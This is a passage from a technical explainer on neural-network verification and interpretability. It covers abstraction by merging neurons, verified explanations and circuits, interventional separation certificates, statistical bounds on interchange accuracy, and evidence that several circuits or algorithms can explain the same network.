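The program makes N̄ smaller by merging neurons in the same layer. It may merge two neurons only if they affect the output in the same direction, so it first splits any neuron with mixed effects into up to four copies, each with some of the original's outgoing connections. After the split, all of a neuron's outgoing weights have the same sign, and raising its value either always raises the output or always lowers it.

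When the program merges neurons that raise the output, it gives the merged neuron the largest of the old weights on each incoming connection and the sum of the old weights on each outgoing one. The merged neuron is therefore at least as active as any neuron it replaces, so this merge can't lower the output. For neurons that lower the output, the program uses the smallest incoming weights instead.

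The following case uses incoming weights from an example by Elboher and colleagues and, for simplicity, sets every outgoing weight to 4. Each neuron outputs its weighted sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

| Neuron | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Value at input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | −3 | 2 |

At (1, 0) the network outputs 4 × (1 + 4 + 2) = 28, its highest value in the region. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 40. Merging all three neurons gives one neuron with incoming weights 4 and −1 and outgoing weight 12. At (1, 0) this smaller network outputs 12 × 4 = 48, which is over the limit. The program runs the same input on the real network and gets 28, so the counterexample is spurious.

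The program scores each neuron by multiplying how much merging changed an incoming weight by how much it changed the neuron's value on the counterexample, then splits off the neuron with the highest score. For A, the weight from x1 and the neuron's value both rose from 1 to 4, so its score is 3 × 3 = 9. C scores 2 × 2 = 4 and B scores 0, so the program splits off A. The new network's highest output is 8 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 36, which proves the property with two neurons instead of three. As with PolyRefine, the choice is not always the best, since splitting off B would have lowered the bound to 32.

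After each split, the output of N̄ is still at least as large as that of N, and the gap between them never grows. If the program undoes every merge, N̄ is identical to N, so the loop must end as long as the underlying verifier does.

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In most cases it was faster than running the same verifier on the original networks. Merging as many neurons as possible at the start almost always worked better than merging fewer. The loop then undid much of the merging, and the final abstract networks averaged about 269 neurons, only 13% fewer than the 310 in the original.

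Later work has extended the method. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds an operation that removes a neuron altogether and a rule for choosing each refinement by how much accuracy it would restore on the counterexample. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) builds on the same merging rule and gives a small example in which the original network outputs −6, the merged network 6, and a partly split network 1. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that produces a proof of its result, including a proof that the smaller network is an over-approximation.

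### Proofs about explanations

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses merged networks to explain individual predictions. Each explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels in an image. A set is sufficient if holding its features at their original values keeps the predicted class the same, however the other features vary within fixed limits. It is minimal if removing any single feature makes it insufficient.

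The merged network returns a range of possible values for each class, much like the set-valued rules that would make a high-level model sound. If the lowest value for the predicted class is above the highest value for every other class, the explanation is sufficient for the original network too. In a simplified example, a network with three input features gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46, so it predicts class 2. The ranges depend on which features stay fixed and how many neurons the program has merged:

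| Fixed features | Network | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 |
| 2 and 3 | Three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 |
| 3 only | Three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 |
| 3 only | Two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 |

With only feature 3 fixed, the ranges overlap in the most heavily merged network, so that network cannot show whether fixing feature 3 is enough. Splitting off one neuron narrows the ranges and shows that fixing feature 3 is enough.

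When a check fails, the program runs the input that caused the failure on the original network. If the prediction changes, the program must keep the feature it was trying to remove. If the prediction stays the same, the counterexample is spurious and the program refines the merged network. This procedure finds the same minimal explanation as a search on the full network, and on three sets of images it took 36% to 56% less time.

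Bassan and colleagues also tested two popular methods that check explanations by sampling, and found that at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient. But a proven explanation took about two minutes for a handwritten digit and almost three hours for a traffic sign, while the faster sampling method took less than a second.

A circuit is closer to a hypothesis about a mechanism than a set of pixels is. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits whose output stays close to the network's for every input in a region around some examples. They give the network and the circuit the same input and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. In one version, the components outside the circuit have fixed values. In a second, those components can take any activations that inputs in the region can produce, which resembles an interchange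 intervention that uses every source input in the region at once.

When a program searched for circuits by checking sampled inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits it found, depending on the dataset, stayed close to the network throughout the region. When it used the verifier, all of them did, and they were only slightly larger. On small photographs of everyday objects, the average circuit size rose from about 16 components to 19, and the search time rose from a quarter of a second to 50 minutes. All the networks were small image classifiers, because current verifiers cannot handle the largest models.

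*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different kind of proof, which guarantees that the search would return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the examples used to find it.

None of these methods produces variables that a person can read. The program merges A, B and C because their effects have the same direction, whether or not they represent anything in common. A circuit identifies which components matter but not what they compute. The second check by Hadad and colleagues bounds the effect of a whole set of activations, which is close to what a set-valued high-level model requires, but somebody would still have to decide which activations count as "carry = 1".

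### Certificates within a set of hypotheses

Khanzadeh and colleagues start from readable hypotheses and accept a weaker guarantee. Their procedure, interventional separation selection (ISS), chooses tests on which candidate models disagree. The analyst sets a radius R, which limits how far an intervention may depart from the original input. ISS stops when no permitted intervention within that radius would separate the remaining candidates.

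The guarantee assumes that the initial set contains the true model. The true model predicts every result correctly, so ISS never discards it. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that every test removes at least one candidate, so k candidates need at most k − 1 tests. When ISS stops, the true model is still in the set, and the other remaining candidates agree with it on every permitted intervention within the radius. The analyst can confirm this agreement without knowing which candidate is true. For continuous quantities, the candidates have to agree only up to a small tolerance, and the guarantee holds up to the same tolerance.

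In one experiment, each picture contains three coloured digits. If the first is below 5, the network must determine whether the second is 5 or more. Otherwise, it must determine this for the third. Ordinary image networks were trained on 60,000 pictures in which large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, and they made no mistakes on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, 26% of the networks' answers disagreed with the rule based on shape, because the networks had learned to use colour.

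ISS audited other networks, which process each digit separately and summarise it in a single unit. The candidates differed in how these units depend on shape and colour. At radius 0.5, the permitted edits could change the colours by a total of half the scale from green to red. ISS used an average of 13.6 edits per picture, with a total cost of 4.0, compared with 33.9 for edits chosen at random. The candidates included the true model for 96% of the pictures. All 1,728 runs on those pictures ended with a certificate, and every certificate held when checked against every permitted intervention. Each certificate covers edits to one picture, so a general claim about the network needs many certificates.

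If the true model is not among the candidates, ISS can certify a wrong one, as the three-bit example shows. Suppose the analyst has only two candidates for what a swap at the o3 site does. One predicts 1 for the base (1, 1, 1) and y(source) for every other base. The other predicts o4(base) OR y(source). They disagree only when the base is (1, 1, 0) and y(source) is 0. The network outputs 1 for such a pair, which eliminates the first candidate. ISS then stops and certifies the second because no other candidate remains. But the second candidate is wrong on six of the 64 pairs, and nothing in the procedure required testing any of them.

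Something similar happened in the three networks that bypass the unit summarising the first digit. Every candidate predicted that changing this unit would affect the output, so ISS never tested whether it did. When the permitted interventions included setting the unit directly, 97% of runs at radius 1 ended with a void certificate, one that the network does not satisfy. Certificates that covered only edits to the picture were correct, because the candidates could still describe how these networks respond to such edits.

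Since the twenty random interventions refuted only 69% of these certificates, about 30% of all runs would still contain an unnoticed error. If a certified model fails on a share ρ of the permitted interventions, ln(1/β)/ρ random tests are enough to catch the error with probability 1 − β. The wrong model in the three-bit example fails on 9.375% of pairs, so 32 tests give a 95% chance of exposing it. For a model that fails on one intervention in a thousand, the same chance would take about 3,000 tests.

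The method also depends on a clean alignment. These networks have one unit per digit, but in a language model the analyst would usually have to learn an alignment first, for example with DAS. The certificate would then also depend on that alignment being right.

### Statistical certificates

Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, gives a range that contains a hypothesis's average score, such as the IIA, with a stated probability. This guarantee holds whether the hypothesis is true or false. The analyst has to say in advance which inputs and interventions the average covers.

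The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate the average to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the analyst needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

randomly chosen tests. Suppose the analyst wants to know the IIA to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Then ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so n is at least ln(40)/0.0008, or 4,612 tests. Halving the margin to 1 point would take four times as many. The size of the network makes no difference to the number of tests, only to the cost of each.

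Asiaee corrects for tests aimed at failures by weighting each result by the test's probability under the original distribution divided by its actual probability. Asiaee also requires that at least a share 1 − α of the tests come from the original distribution. Each test's actual probability is therefore at least 1 − α times its original one, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

The correction makes the estimate less certain. If half the tests target known failures, as in the earlier three-bit example, α is 0.5 and the largest possible weight is 2. The simple bound is then twice as wide, and estimating to within 2 percentage points could take 18,445 tests instead of 4,612.

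Asiaee's more elaborate method avoids much of this extra work. For each possible value of the average, a hypothetical gambler bets against that value as the results come in. The method rules out a value once its gambler has multiplied the starting stake by 20, because the chance of this ever happening is at most 5% if the value is correct. The analyst can check after every test and stop at any time. When nearly all the results are the same, the gamblers betting against wrong values win quickly, so few tests are needed.

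Asiaee tried both methods on simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits, and on circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. For the digit network, each test swapped some of the hidden units with values from another picture and compared the full and simplified networks' answers. For GPT-2, the score was the share of the model's preference for the correct name that returned when the circuit's original activations were put back into a corrupted prompt. The table shows how many tests it took to certify a score of at least 90% or 95%, using versions of both methods that allow repeated checking:

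| What was tested | Score | 90%, simple bound | 90%, betting | 95%, simple bound | 95%, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network cut from 512 hidden units to 256 | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 | 6,888 | 252 |
| GPT-2 circuit with 13 attention heads | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 | over 2,000 | 357 |
| GPT-2 circuit with 3 attention heads | 96.4% | over 2,000 | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 |

Aiming the tests did not always help. For the digit network in the table, it raised the number of tests needed for 90% from 64 to 131. Aimed tests are better at finding failures than at confirming that there are few.

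The choice of interventions mattered far more than the choice of statistical method. The 99.0% score comes from tests that swapped each retained unit with 10% probability. At 50%, the same simplified network scored 69%, and no simplified network reached 90%.

A hypothesis with a high average score can also fail in rare cases, which a proof would rule out. Asiaee notes that a precisely estimated score does not establish that the hypothesis describes the network's causal structure. The circuits with 3 and 13 heads both pass at 95%, so the analyst cannot use the certificate to decide which is the better explanation.

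### More than one hypothesis can survive

The two equivalent formulas for the three-bit network, (o1 AND o2) OR o3 and (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), show how two hypotheses can pass the same tests. Suppose the analyst swaps activations only at the site that carries o3. The first formula predicts

(o1(base) AND o2(base)) OR o3(source),

and the second predicts

(o1(base) OR o3(source)) AND (o2(base) OR o3(source)).

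These are always equal, so both hypotheses have an IIA of 100% on all 64 pairs. To distinguish the hypotheses, the analyst has to look for sites that carry their other variables, such as o1 AND o2.

Testing every variable is not always enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to list every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Simpler steps can be combined in several ways to compute XOR. For example, an algorithm can check that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for 01 and 10.

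The researchers first wrote down two such algorithms and searched for alignments. They found 159 with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. Next, they worked in the other direction, first identifying circuits that compute XOR without the rest of the network and then asking what each neuron in them might represent. They found 85 perfect circuits, which had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

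These totals include the same algorithm placed at different sites, which many researchers would consider a smaller problem than two different algorithms. But the network provides no basis for choosing even between the two algorithms, since both pass perfectly. The result also doesn't depend on the unrestricted alignment maps that let any algorithm fit any network, because each alignment here only sorts the activations of chosen neurons into 0 and 1.

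As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

Exhaustive searches are impossible in language models, but researchers have found several signs of the same problem there. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions. To answer "Scar", for instance, a model must first work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is "Simba". This usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

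Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Across three small models, the full group changed the preferred answer for 28 questions. For 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. An analyst who found only one of the two might have concluded that the model stores the intermediate step there.

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a simple copying task with common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of words returned different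 circuits. The researchers also trained small networks to use two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less reassuring result on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied the search method as well as the prompts, using only settings other researchers had published. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour was almost unrelated. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about how the model works. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers.

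Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only their layers, the statements still differed for 27% of pairs. Makou and colleagues used the same search method throughout, which may be why their circuits were interchangeable and Mahale's were not.

Preferring the simplest explanation solves the problem only in some cases. In an example by Hadad and colleagues, a network computes the bit x2 by combining six components with XOR. One component holds x2 and is a complete circuit by itself. Another circuit XORs a component that holds x1 with one that holds x1 XOR x2, which also gives x2, and it needs both components. The first circuit is smaller, so a preference for simplicity would select it. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two equally small explanations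 that are mirror images of each other, so no preference for simplicity could choose between them.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different underlying quantities but predict the same results. An analyst who wants to predict how a network responds to certain interventions can use any hypothesis that ISS has validly certified for those interventions, because all the surviving hypotheses agree on them. But saying which algorithm the network runs requires evidence that rules out the other surviving hypotheses. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a hypothesis to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for ignoring any part it leaves out.
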